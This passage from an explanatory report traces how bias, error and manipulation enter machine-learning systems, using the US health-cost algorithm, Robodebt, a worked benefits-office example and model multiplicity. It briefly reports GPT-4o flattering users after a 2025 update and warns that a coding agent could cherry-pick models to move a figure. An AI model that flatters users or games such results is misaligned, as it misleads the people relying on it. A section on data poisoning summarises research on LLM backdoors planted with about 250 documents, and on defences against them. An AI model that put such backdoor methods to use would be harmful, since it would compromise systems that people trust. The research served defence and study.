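A well-known case followed this pattern. US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

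The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Outsiders rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but the researchers had this one's inputs, target and scores, along with records of the patients' later health.

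The algorithm did not use race, and it was designed to predict each patient's total medical costs for the year. That target was defensible, since sicker patients generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money. But Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach care even with insurance, and that distrust or doctors' biases may also play a part. Because of this gap, a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8.

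Testing the algorithm against costs would not have exposed this. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so by that measure the algorithm treated the two groups about equally. Outside evaluators might also have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

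The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the hospital was missing. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which aren't known in advance, so a hospital should not expect to reach 46.5% by changing the target. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three models in the same way on the hospital's own data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Each model was also reasonably good at predicting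 the other two outcomes, so a team that looked only at accuracy could easily have concluded that the choice of target hardly mattered.

Human review did little to make up for the bad target. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a trial, and they were still working on a version for release when the paper was published. The manufacturer's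 cooperation suggests that it made an honest error, one shared by most of its industry.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule-based system with no machine learning. Officials chose a rule, and a computer program applied it. Because no training data could have been at fault, the case shows how much damage the framing decision can do by itself.

The government introduced the scheme in 2015 to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights. If the average exceeded what the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income. Anyone who did not send in evidence to the contrary received a demand for repayment, sometimes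 for benefits going back to 2010–11.

Someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses the job has an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They claim benefits for the other half and correctly report earning nothing. The program then calculates that they had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. A tester could have confirmed that every calculation was correct. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry noted in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

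Officials doubted the scheme's legality from the beginning. In 2014, the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, asked the social services minister for permission to continue. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found that the department had recognised in this request that the law needed to change. Yet the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

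After public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017. Social Services sent the Ombudsman the 2014 advice and new, more favourable advice. According to the royal commission, the new advice was wrong and its author had been under pressure. The department also falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since 2014. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. It continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law.

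Officials had planned 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion. Instead, The New Daily (2023) reported, the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and in 2020 reached an A$1.2 billion settlement with victims. The royal commission put the net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to *Robodebt* by the Australian Greens, a political party that opposed the scheme.

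The findings support incentive most strongly among the four causes of a corrupted decision. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) records the inquiry's view that public servants went to remarkable lengths to oblige ministers on a "quest for savings". The National Anti-Corruption Commission similarly blamed a rushed timetable and a senior official who put unreasonable pressure on staff. Error also contributed, since the commission found that the branch behind the scheme was profoundly ignorant of social security law.

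The evidence for abuse of office is narrower. The royal commission reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's weak legal basis, and referred six people to the anti-corruption commission. The anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in corrupt conduct. One, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services staff in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging. The other, a Social Services official, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including the minister, and stressed that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. Australian law also defines corrupt conduct broadly enough to include a breach of public trust without private gain, so the conduct of the two officials might not meet the definition that Köbis and colleagues use. The findings did not involve tampering, because the program did what its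 designers intended.

### Checks before anyone starts building

Robodebt did have a written case and an approval gate, but the proposal that the Cabinet committee read and approved left out the most important fact. It was also one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio, and ministers relied on departments to vouch for their own submissions. A written case is therefore most useful when someone other than its author can test it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such measures, including their data sources, and give them to the finance department to examine. Worked examples would also help, because ministers would not have needed legal training to see what was wrong in the case of the worker who lost a job halfway through the year.

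Legal review has to be independent for much the same reason. The royal commission recommended that each proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and indicate whether the government's own solicitor agrees. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that, with competent independent advice, Robodebt would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, or not at all. By February 2026, the government had reported that these recommendations were in force. But legal review can prevent only some bad aims. A lawyer might well have approved the American health algorithm, which left out race and pursued an ordinary commercial goal.

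Recording the option not to build would make officials compare the system with simpler alternatives, such as the city's new form or more inspectors. Someone who will not profit from building the system should make the comparison, because a provider has little reason to recommend a form instead. ING's go/no-go decision after the first round of work serves a similar purpose. However, when Trabelsi and colleagues reviewed 18 methods for turning a business problem into a specification, only six included go/no-go criteria.

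Their review found even less help with choosing what to predict. They rated how well each of 18 methods, including CRISP-DM, CRISP-ML(Q) and the revisions that came out of the ING study, supports seven steps, from describing the problem to planning deployment. Only two methods gave strong guidance on turning a goal into a specific question or decision. None gave strong guidance on turning that question into a machine-learning task, and only four gave partial guidance, although 15 listed the task or the algorithm among their outputs. A team using these methods knows when to make the choice but has to work out how. The ratings suggest that a city can follow a respected method exactly and still pick its target by habit or convenience, but they are based on published descriptions, so they don't show that teams using these methods choose badly.

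People affected by a system may notice problems that its designers miss. Casual workers could have told the Australian government that their pay varied from one fortnight to the next. The royal commission recommended consulting advocacy groups before changing the social security system, and listening to frontline staff while designing new programmes. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a stage called co-framing, in which citizens, specialists and technologists together produce a shared definition of the problem, an initial list of risks and a plan for further participation. Their questions include which communities the system will affect, how similar systems have failed, and how citizens' views will change the original problem statement.

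That last question separates co-framing from most consultation, where experts usually keep control of the problem definition, according to Mushkani and colleagues. Their model would also give communities a right of veto. Applicants at the benefits office might explain that the rent question confuses everyone, which would strengthen the case for changing the form instead of building a model. But the proposal is untested, and it draws on four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates but no lay citizens. One participant said that monthly meetings would be sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Co-framing is also harder for a fraud-detection system, because the city may not want to tell every applicant exactly what its inspectors look for. The city could still ask applicants what the system should be for and which mistakes would hurt them most.

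## Data collection and labelling

During the data collection and labelling stage, an organisation gathers the examples its model will learn from and attaches an answer to each. The city already knows what it wants the model to predict, but it still has to decide which past applications to train the model on and whose judgement to accept on whether each one was proper. Later teams rarely revisit these decisions, because a finished dataset looks like a record of facts.

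ISO/IEC's general AI vocabulary has no separate stage for data, but its *Data life cycle framework* (2023) has stages for data planning, data acquisition and data preparation before model building. A separate planning stage lets a reviewer compare the data the team needed with the data it found.

### The decisions that make a dataset

Somebody has to choose whom to sample. A dataset's target population is the people it should describe, and its development sample is the people who end up in it. The city's target population could be everyone who applied in the last five years, or only those who applied under the current rules. Online applications are the cheapest to collect, but sampling only those leaves out everyone who applied on paper.

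The team also chooses what to measure. It needs features, the inputs to the model, such as declared income or household size, and a label. Often nobody can observe what matters, so the team uses a proxy, a measurable substitute. A bank uses a credit score as a proxy for whether someone is likely to repay. The city's label, an inspector's conclusion, is a proxy for whether an application was really improper.

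It also matters who assigns the labels. The city's inspectors wrote their conclusions to close files, and nobody told them that a model would later learn from those conclusions. Other projects pay annotators or specialists to label data for training. Batzolis and colleagues make annotation a separate stage because the people who assign labels can corrupt them. They also make synthetic data, which is generated by another model, a separate stage because models trained repeatedly on model output can deteriorate, and biases can grow from one round to the next.

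Then the team decides what to discard. Most teams remove duplicates, impossible values and incomplete records, but removing incomplete records can affect some groups more than others. Suppose 10% of applications from district B lack a figure for rent, compared with 2% from district A. Dropping them removes 500 households from B and 100 from A, and the removed households will tend to be those whose circumstances don't fit the form. A team can also clean its data too thoroughly. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes models for detecting eye disease that were trained on spotless images and then failed in use because of small specks of dust.

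The last decision is what to record about where the data came from. This is easy to neglect because the model doesn't need this information to train well. But without it, a "proper" label in the benefits office's data could mean either that an inspector checked and found nothing wrong or that nobody checked.

### How the city's records make one district look worse

Last year the city's inspectors checked 400 applications in district B and 100 in district A. They chose the applications at random within each district and identified every improper one they checked. The office's database marks an application as proper unless an inspector has found it improper.

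| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Really improper | 200 (4%) | 200 (4%) |
| Checked by an inspector | 100 | 400 |
| Found improper | 4 | 16 |
| Improper, as a share of all records | 4 ÷ 5,000 = 0.08% | 16 ÷ 5,000 = 0.32% |
| Improper, as a share of checked applications | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | 16 ÷ 400 = 4% |

If a developer trains a model on all 10,000 records, B's applications will appear four times as likely to be improper as A's in the training data, even though the true rates are equal. The whole gap comes from the 9,500 applications that nobody checked. Of these, 380 are improper but labelled "proper", which is 19 times the number of improper applications that the inspectors found.

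Gathering more data in the same way doesn't help. After five years, the database holds 80 improper applications out of 25,000 from district B and 20 out of 25,000 from A, so the ratio is still four to one. The extra records only make the wrong answer look more certain, because a gap this large would now be even less likely to arise by chance. If the city then uses the model to choose whom to inspect, those inspections will produce next year's labels, which creates a feedback loop.

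The developer can fix this in two simple ways. One is to drop the unchecked applications and train only on the 500 that inspectors checked, where 4% were improper in both districts. The other is to estimate how many improper applications each district has by weighting each checked application by the number it represents. In district B, inspectors checked one application in 12.5, so the 16 improper ones they found represent 16 × 12.5 = 200. In district A, they checked one in 50, so the 4 they found represent 4 × 50 = 200.

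Both repairs work only if the inspectors chose what to inspect at random within each district, which real inspectors rarely do. If they went to district A only after a tip-off, they might find 12 improper applications in 100 checks, and A would look three times as bad as B. The repaired data also has only four improper applications out of 100 for district A. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 10%, and a model can't learn much about the district from so few examples. After the repair, more inspections in A would help.

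### Seven sources of harm

People often describe a problem like the city's as "biased data". Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, think the phrase covers too many different faults to help anyone repair them. Their 2019 paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, listed six sources of harm and placed each at a point in the lifecycle. The 2021 version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, added learning bias as a seventh.

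Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data, so a team can sample and measure perfectly and still build a harmful model. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so image search results for "CEO" that matched this share would be about 95% men. Whether the results should match it is a value judgement, and Suresh and Guttag want the people affected to have a say in it.

Representation bias occurs when a dataset has too few examples of some group, so the model does worse for that group. It arises when a team defines its target population and samples from it. The team may have sampled the wrong place or time, for example by using data from Boston to make predictions about Indianapolis. It may have reached only part of the population, such as patients who were ill enough for a doctor to order a test. Even a perfectly representative sample can include too few people from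 a minority. If 5% of the people in a medical dataset are pregnant, the model has few examples of pregnancy to learn from. About 45% of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet, a widely used dataset, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Models trained on it were worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan.

Measurement bias arises when a team chooses, collects or computes features and labels. A proxy may be too simple, as when a university uses grades to measure a student's success. The method of measurement may also differ between groups. A company that monitors one factory more closely than another will record more mistakes there. Accuracy may differ too. Doctors misdiagnose some conditions more often in some groups, so a diagnosis is a less reliable sign of illness in those groups. American courts have used risk scores based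 partly on arrests, but police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same amount of crime leads to more arrests there. The US health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness had the same kind of fault.

Aggregation bias arises during model building, when developers use a single model for groups in which the same input means different things. Doctors use a blood measure called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, but its levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. A single model that predicts complications may therefore not work well for any group, even if all groups are equally represented in the data.

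Learning bias also arises during building, when a training choice widens the gaps in a model's performance. Compressing a model can do this, because a smaller model has less capacity and tends to keep what it learned about common cases at the expense of rare ones.

Evaluation bias arises when the test data doesn't represent the people the model will be used on, or when the measure of success hides failures. Dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two collections commonly used to test face analysis, so commercial products that did badly on their faces could still score well overall.

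Deployment bias arises when people use a model for a purpose it wasn't designed for, or interpret its output in ways its designers didn't expect. For example, a judge might use a score designed to predict future crime to help decide the length of a prison sentence.

### Why the remedy has to match the fault

Suresh and Guttag also describe the process as a chain of functions, each of which turns one thing into another. Let *X* stand for applicants' real circumstances and *Y* for whether each application is really improper. Nobody at the city has either of these in a database. What it has comes from the following steps:

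- *s*, the sampling function, picks the *n* people in the dataset from the *N* people in the target population.
- *r* turns their real circumstances *X* into recorded features *X′*, and *t* turns the true answers *Y* into recorded labels *Y′*.
- Training produces *f*, which predicts *Y′* from *X′*. Ideally it would predict *Y* from *X*, but the developers have no way to train it on those.
- *k* takes the model's predictions on test data and computes a measure of quality, such as accuracy.
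- *h* turns a prediction into a real decision *d*, using any other information *z* that is available. When a caseworker sees a high score, remembers a telephone call with the applicant and decides not to send an inspector, that is *h* at work.

Two imaginary colleagues show why it matters which function is at fault. One is building a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other wants to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates, and his model rarely picks women. He copies his colleague and collects many more records of women, but nothing changes. (In the 2021 version, a model that detects heart attacks replaces the smile detector.)

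The smile detector had a fault in *s*, the sampling step, because the data included too few women. Its labels were sound, since people can generally tell whether someone in a picture is smiling. The hiring model had a fault in *t*, the labelling step. Suppose the raters gave every woman one point less than an equally qualified man. The gap would be one point whether the data included 100 women or 10,000, because each new record would be labelled in the same way. A better label would be how well people did the job once hired, provided that their managers didn't judge them with the same bias.

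The reverse mistake is also possible. If the first colleague had hired experts to label her pictures more carefully, she would have been fixing *t*, but the detector would still have had too few pictures of women to learn from. Collecting more data works only if the recorded features and labels are already good enough, and people who propose it rarely state that assumption.

The error in the city's data comes from *t*, which marks unchecked applications as proper. Adding another 5,000 applications from district A changes *s*, but about 4 of them would be marked improper and the rest proper. Choosing a more powerful algorithm changes *f*, but the new model will still learn to predict the same labels. Testing on last year's records won't reveal the error, because *k* compares the predictions with labels produced by the same *t*. The city could change *h* by asking caseworkers to treat high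 scores from district B with caution, but they would have to guess how much to discount each score.

The table places all seven sources in this scheme.

| Source of harm | Where it arises | Part of the chain | Possible example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world, before collection | *X* and *Y* themselves | People who read the form's language poorly make more real mistakes, and the model singles them out |
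| Representation bias | Defining and sampling the population | The choice of population, or *s* | The data leaves out paper applications |
| Measurement bias | Choosing and recording features and labels | *r* and *t* | Unchecked applications count as proper |
| Aggregation bias | Building | The form of *f* | A sudden fall in income is suspicious for a salaried applicant but normal for a seasonal worker |
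| Learning bias | Building | How training arrives at *f* | A smaller model loses accuracy on rare types of household |
| Evaluation bias | Evaluation | *k*, or the test data | The test files come almost entirely from one district |
| Deployment bias | Use | *h* | Staff treat a high score as proof and stop payments |

Suresh and Guttag classify historical bias differently in the two versions. In 2019, they put it under *r* and *t* with measurement bias, and concluded that changing the sample would probably not help with either. By 2021, they had moved it to the distribution of *X* and *Y*. The later position is more consistent, because they define historical bias as something that survives perfect measurement, so it can't be a fault in measuring. It also allows another remedy, which is to deliberately sample some groups more than others so that the data no longer mirrors the world. An image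 search company could do this with its pictures of chief executives.

Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap. The city has a measurement problem while the unchecked applications stay in the data labelled "proper". If a developer drops them, only 100 applications from district A remain, and the city has a representation problem instead. An auditor should therefore ask what the team did with the unchecked applications before classifying the problem.

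Finding the faulty function does not establish who or what caused the fault. Labels in district B could be wrong because inspectors misread a rule, the office rewards them for each improper application they find, a supervisor told them to be lenient with district A, or somebody edited the database. All four are faults in *t*. Suresh and Guttag's framework can direct the auditor to the labels, but the auditor needs other evidence to tell whether the cause was error, incentives, abuse of office or tampering. Suresh and Guttag also decline to offer a checklist of remedies, because it would suggest that a complete set of general solutions exists.

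### Data cascades

A fault in the data is often discovered years later by people who had no part in causing it. Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research used the term "data cascade" for a series of events in which a problem with data causes more and more trouble at later stages. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes purposes such as detecting cancer, assessing loans and detecting landslides. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

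The most common trigger of cascades, affecting 54.7% of interviewees, was a mismatch between the training data and conditions in the physical world. In a road safety project in India, a slight movement of a camera could stop the system from detecting traffic violations. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. Another trigger, affecting 43.4%, was a lack of expertise in the subject. In fields such as medicine and wildlife biology, developers defined the correct answers, merged records or discarded data, and consulted specialists only when something went wrong.

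In one of these projects, which resembles the city's, developers in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and patrollers told them the predicted locations were wrong. The developers then learned that most past poaching attacks were missing from their data. If the patrols, already short of resources, had followed the model, they might have concentrated on a few areas and left poachers free to work elsewhere.

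Conflicting rewards were a trigger for 32.1%, often because the partners who collected the data had different priorities from the developers or didn't understand how the data would be used. The remaining 20.8% suffered from poor documentation between organisations, which is a failed handoff. It led some teams to discard part or all of a dataset, and they mostly discovered the problem by chance, while looking through individual records. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people reported several triggers.)

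Most of these developers knew that data quality mattered. But published work on models brought them prestige and jobs, while careful work on data was slow and hard for others to see. Clients expected impressive results, and some developers tuned their models to perform well in demonstrations. In their university courses, they had mostly practised on small, clean datasets. They had no direct measure of data quality, so they judged it by the accuracy of the whole system. In terms of the four causes of a corrupted decision, most of this is error that incentives allowed to persist.

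The researchers found their interviewees through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, so the 92% figure is not an estimate of how many AI projects have cascades. They relied on what people told them because the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. The interviews also took place before large language models came into wide use. Still, the researchers concluded that early action could often have prevented the cascades, and a team that waits for its model's accuracy to fall will usually act late.

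### Data poisoning

The problems described so far can arise without anyone intending harm, but data poisoning is deliberate. A survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes attacks that make a model worse in general, for example by switching labels, from backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

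Large language models learn from more public text than anyone can read. Earlier research generally assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of it, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports evidence against this. About 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

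The result has limits. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and earlier work had found that more dangerous behaviour, such as ignoring safety rules, was harder to implant. Nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean data somewhat weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors would survive the safety training that developers do before release. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that routine filtering removes most planted text, and found that later fine-tuning reduced its influence more in larger models than in smaller ones.

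A model's general quality seems to depend on what share of its training data is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage Δ grew with the share of corrupted text ε, roughly as Δ = *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. The percentage of bad data is therefore useful to know when the worry is a generally worse model, but a backdoor can succeed even when that percentage is close to zero.

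The city's model is far smaller and learns from tables, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to it. But its dataset contains so few improper applications that a clerk could make district A look free of them by changing four labels out of 10,000.

### Checks on the data

A provenance record states where each part of a dataset came from, how it was selected, who labelled it and under what instructions, and what has been changed or removed since. For the city, the most valuable entries would show whether an inspector checked each application and why (at random, after a tip-off or because of a high score). Both repairs to the city's data depend on that information. If the office never recorded it, later analysts can't tell the 9,500 unchecked applications from the 480 that inspectors checked and found proper. The record should also cover discarded data, so that analysts can see whether the deletions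 were mainly from one district. ISO/IEC treat retiring the data and retiring the system as separate stages, since an organisation may need to delete, archive or reuse its records at a different time.

Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records can reveal sensitive information about an organisation's computer systems. The city could store a digital fingerprint of each version of the dataset with an outside auditor. The fingerprint changes if anyone edits the file, so it would reveal the clerk's later changes to four labels, but not a false conclusion that an inspector wrote in the original record.

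Independent relabelling can do that. A second inspector examines a sample of the same applications without seeing the first one's conclusions, and somebody compares the two sets of labels. If they disagree mostly about one inspector's cases, or mostly about district B, the auditor knows where to look. The sample has to include applications that the database marks as proper without a check. In a random 100 of those, a second inspector would find about four improper ones, enough to show that "proper" doesn't mean what the developers assumed. But agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two inspectors who both treat a misdated rent receipt as an improper claim will agree every time, just as a second panel of raters might share the first panel's low opinion of women. It helps if the second labeller has a different background. One research team studying the social media posts of young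 people involved in gangs in Chicago hired members of the community to interpret the posts, and these interpreters recognised some apparently aggressive ones as lyrics by a local rapper.

Random samples reveal improper applications that inspectors habitually miss, but they reduce the total number found. If the city sets aside 50 of its 500 yearly inspections for applications chosen at random, those 50 will find about two improper ones. If the model would find 200 improper applications in 500 inspections, the 50 lowest-scoring cases that the random sample replaces would include at most about 20 of them. The city therefore finds up to 18 fewer a year, but it gets labels that don't depend on past suspicion. Fifty inspections are too few to compare the districts reliably, so the city would have to pool several years of results or do one larger check.

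Random checks are also much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a reviewer reads 10,000 documents at random from a collection of 100 million, and 1% of the collection is faulty, the reviewer will see about 100 bad documents. If an attacker has planted 250, the chance of seeing even one is about 1 in 40. Defending against backdoors therefore requires methods that look for suspicious patterns, which the survey groups by when they act. Before training, developers can search for unusual examples and remove them. During training, they can limit the influence of examples they don't trust. After training, they can look for signs of poisoning in the model itself, but this typically requires a small set of data known to be clean, such as a carefully labelled sample that the team has kept out of everyone's reach.

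Separation of duties means that no single person can select, label, change and approve the data. At the benefits office, inspectors would write the labels, a data team would prepare them without being able to alter them, and any deletion would need a second signature. A deputy mayor who wanted to protect district A would then have to persuade several people instead of one. If the city pays the provider for each improper application found, the provider should have no part in deciding what counts as improper. Splitting the work doesn't correct a mistake that everybody shares, and each added handoff is another chance to lose the note explaining that "proper" often means "not checked".

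## Building and tuning the model

During the building stage, developers turn a dataset into a working model. Good data narrows the range of models they could build, but many remain. Suppose the city has repaired its records, so that unchecked applications no longer count as proper. Its developers could still train hundreds of models that identify about the same number of improper applications, but inspectors would visit a somewhat different set of households under each one.

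### What the developers choose

Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to return to prison within five years of release. Staff use its results in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built alternatives to RisCanvi, and their comparison shows how much depends on choices that look purely technical.

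Developers first choose the inputs, which means deciding what kinds of facts should count. RisCanvi has 43 inputs, of which 20 describe things a prisoner can't change, such as age at first offence, and 23 describe things that can change, such as education. An input can also stand in for something the developers left out. If the city removes the district from its model but keeps the landlord's name, the model may infer the district from the name. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) recommends a design review, borrowed from computer security, in which reviewers ask which inputs a model uses, whether any could cause problems, and what happens automatically after a prediction.

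The objective is the quantity a model is trained to improve. Plain accuracy can be a misleading objective, as it would be with the city's applications, 4% of which are improper. RisCanvi was right about 71.5% of the people released in Catalonia in 2019, barely more than the 71% it would have scored by predicting that nobody would return to prison, and it missed 84% of those who did return. Singh and Castillo instead trained their models to improve balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of returners a model identifies correctly and the percentage of non-returners it identifies correctly. RisCanvi scores 55% on that measure and their models about 70%.

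The type of model affects how easily people can check it. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with a complex model that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo got almost the same balanced accuracy (70.0% against 70.7%) from a simple scorecard that adds up whole-number points. They also designed the scorecard so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score.

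A threshold then turns the score into a decision. RisCanvi has thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and lowering one flags more of the people who will return, but also more of those who won't. The city's 500 inspections determine its threshold, but officials could set a separate threshold for each district. Raising district A's would protect its residents without changing the model.

With a large language model, developers also choose the written examples and preference judgements that shape its behaviour after initial training. The guidance they give evaluators works as a training objective, so if it rewards answers that please users, the model may learn to flatter them, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did after an update in 2025. Batzolis and colleagues consider security decisions at this stage the most consequential and least reversible in the lifecycle, because filters added at deployment can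 seldom repair a compromised model.

### Model multiplicity

Model multiplicity means that many models can perform equally well on the same task while working differently or deciding individual cases differently. The city's developers might end up with these three:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Improper applications found | 200 | 200 | 200 |
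| Honest households inspected in district A | 125 | 175 | 150 |
| Honest households inspected in district B | 175 | 125 | 150 |

Suppose Models 1 and 2 each select 500 applications for inspection, and 350 of these are the same. Each model's other 150 include 50 improper applications and 100 from honest households. The city's choice of model therefore determines which of two groups of 100 honest households is inspected. The city can't use accuracy to choose, because both models make 500 mistakes in 10,000 applications. Each selects 300 honest households and misses 200 improper applications.

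Two models that give yes-or-no answers disagree about a case only when exactly one of them is wrong. Models 1 and 2 each make 500 mistakes, so they could disagree about at most 1,000 applications. They actually disagree about 300, because they share 350 of their mistakes. Models can disagree more when prediction is harder. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about as many as 60%.

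Researchers call the set of models with nearly equal error the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. If *L*\* is the error of the best model and ε is a tolerance, the set contains every model *f* whose error satisfies *L*(*f*) ≤ (1 + ε)*L*\*. For example, if the best model has an error of 0.1000 and the tolerance is 1%, the set includes every model with an error of at most 0.1010.

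In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how far a developer with a motive could exploit this. They trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four public datasets, varying the model type, settings, data cleaning and random starting point. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. They chose a reference model as a developer acting in good faith would, then counted the people for whom at least one near-equal model reversed its decision.

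| What the models predict | Reversible decisions, 1% tolerance | 1% tolerance plus extra checks | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a US resident has a high income | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Whether a US homeowner will repay a loan | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Whether a Florida defendant will be rearrested | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Whether a German bank customer is a good credit risk | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

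The extra checks covered how well a model ranked people, whether its probabilities matched the outcomes, and how evenly it spread favourable decisions across groups. They reduced the number of reversible decisions, but many remained. The researchers could pick a different model for each person, so a single model would not necessarily reverse all the decisions counted in the percentages. The German figures also come from only 200 people.

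In the Catalan case, Singh and Castillo collected 78 similarly accurate models. The figure to compare with the table is the roughly 30% of prisoners for whom at least one model gave a different result from the others. Most of these prisoners were close to the threshold. Agreement between pairs of models looks more reassuring, since two picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen prisoner 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement was high partly because they had included only models with small gaps between groups and scores that moved in a sensible direction.

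A developer who edits the numbers inside a finished model can reverse even decisions that aren't borderline. Across the four datasets, Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision on all but one person in the data used to compare models while staying within the 1% tolerance. They changed one person's decision at a time and left the other decisions in the training and comparison data unchanged.

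### Favouritism and fairness

The deputy mayor who wants to protect district A would choose Model 1. Nobody would have to alter the data or falsify a test. The provider could truthfully say that no other candidate was more accurate, and a mayor from district B could defend Model 2 in the same way.

The same discretion affects figures that guide policy or lawsuits. Chou and colleagues used models to estimate how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California is due to climate change. Their reference model gave an estimate of 32%. By selecting among models whose error was within 1% of the reference model's, they could get anything from 48% down to −11%, which would mean that climate change had reduced the risk. They also warn that a coding agent told to compare models and improve some figure could select models this way without anyone intending it.

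Developers can also use multiplicity to find a less discriminatory model, which for the city would be Model 3. Singh and Castillo started with an accurate scorecard and searched models within 1% of its training error for the one with the smallest difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On people released in 2019, the largest remaining difference was about five percentage points. A developer who stops at the first accurate model may therefore accept a disparity that the city could have avoided with little loss of accuracy.

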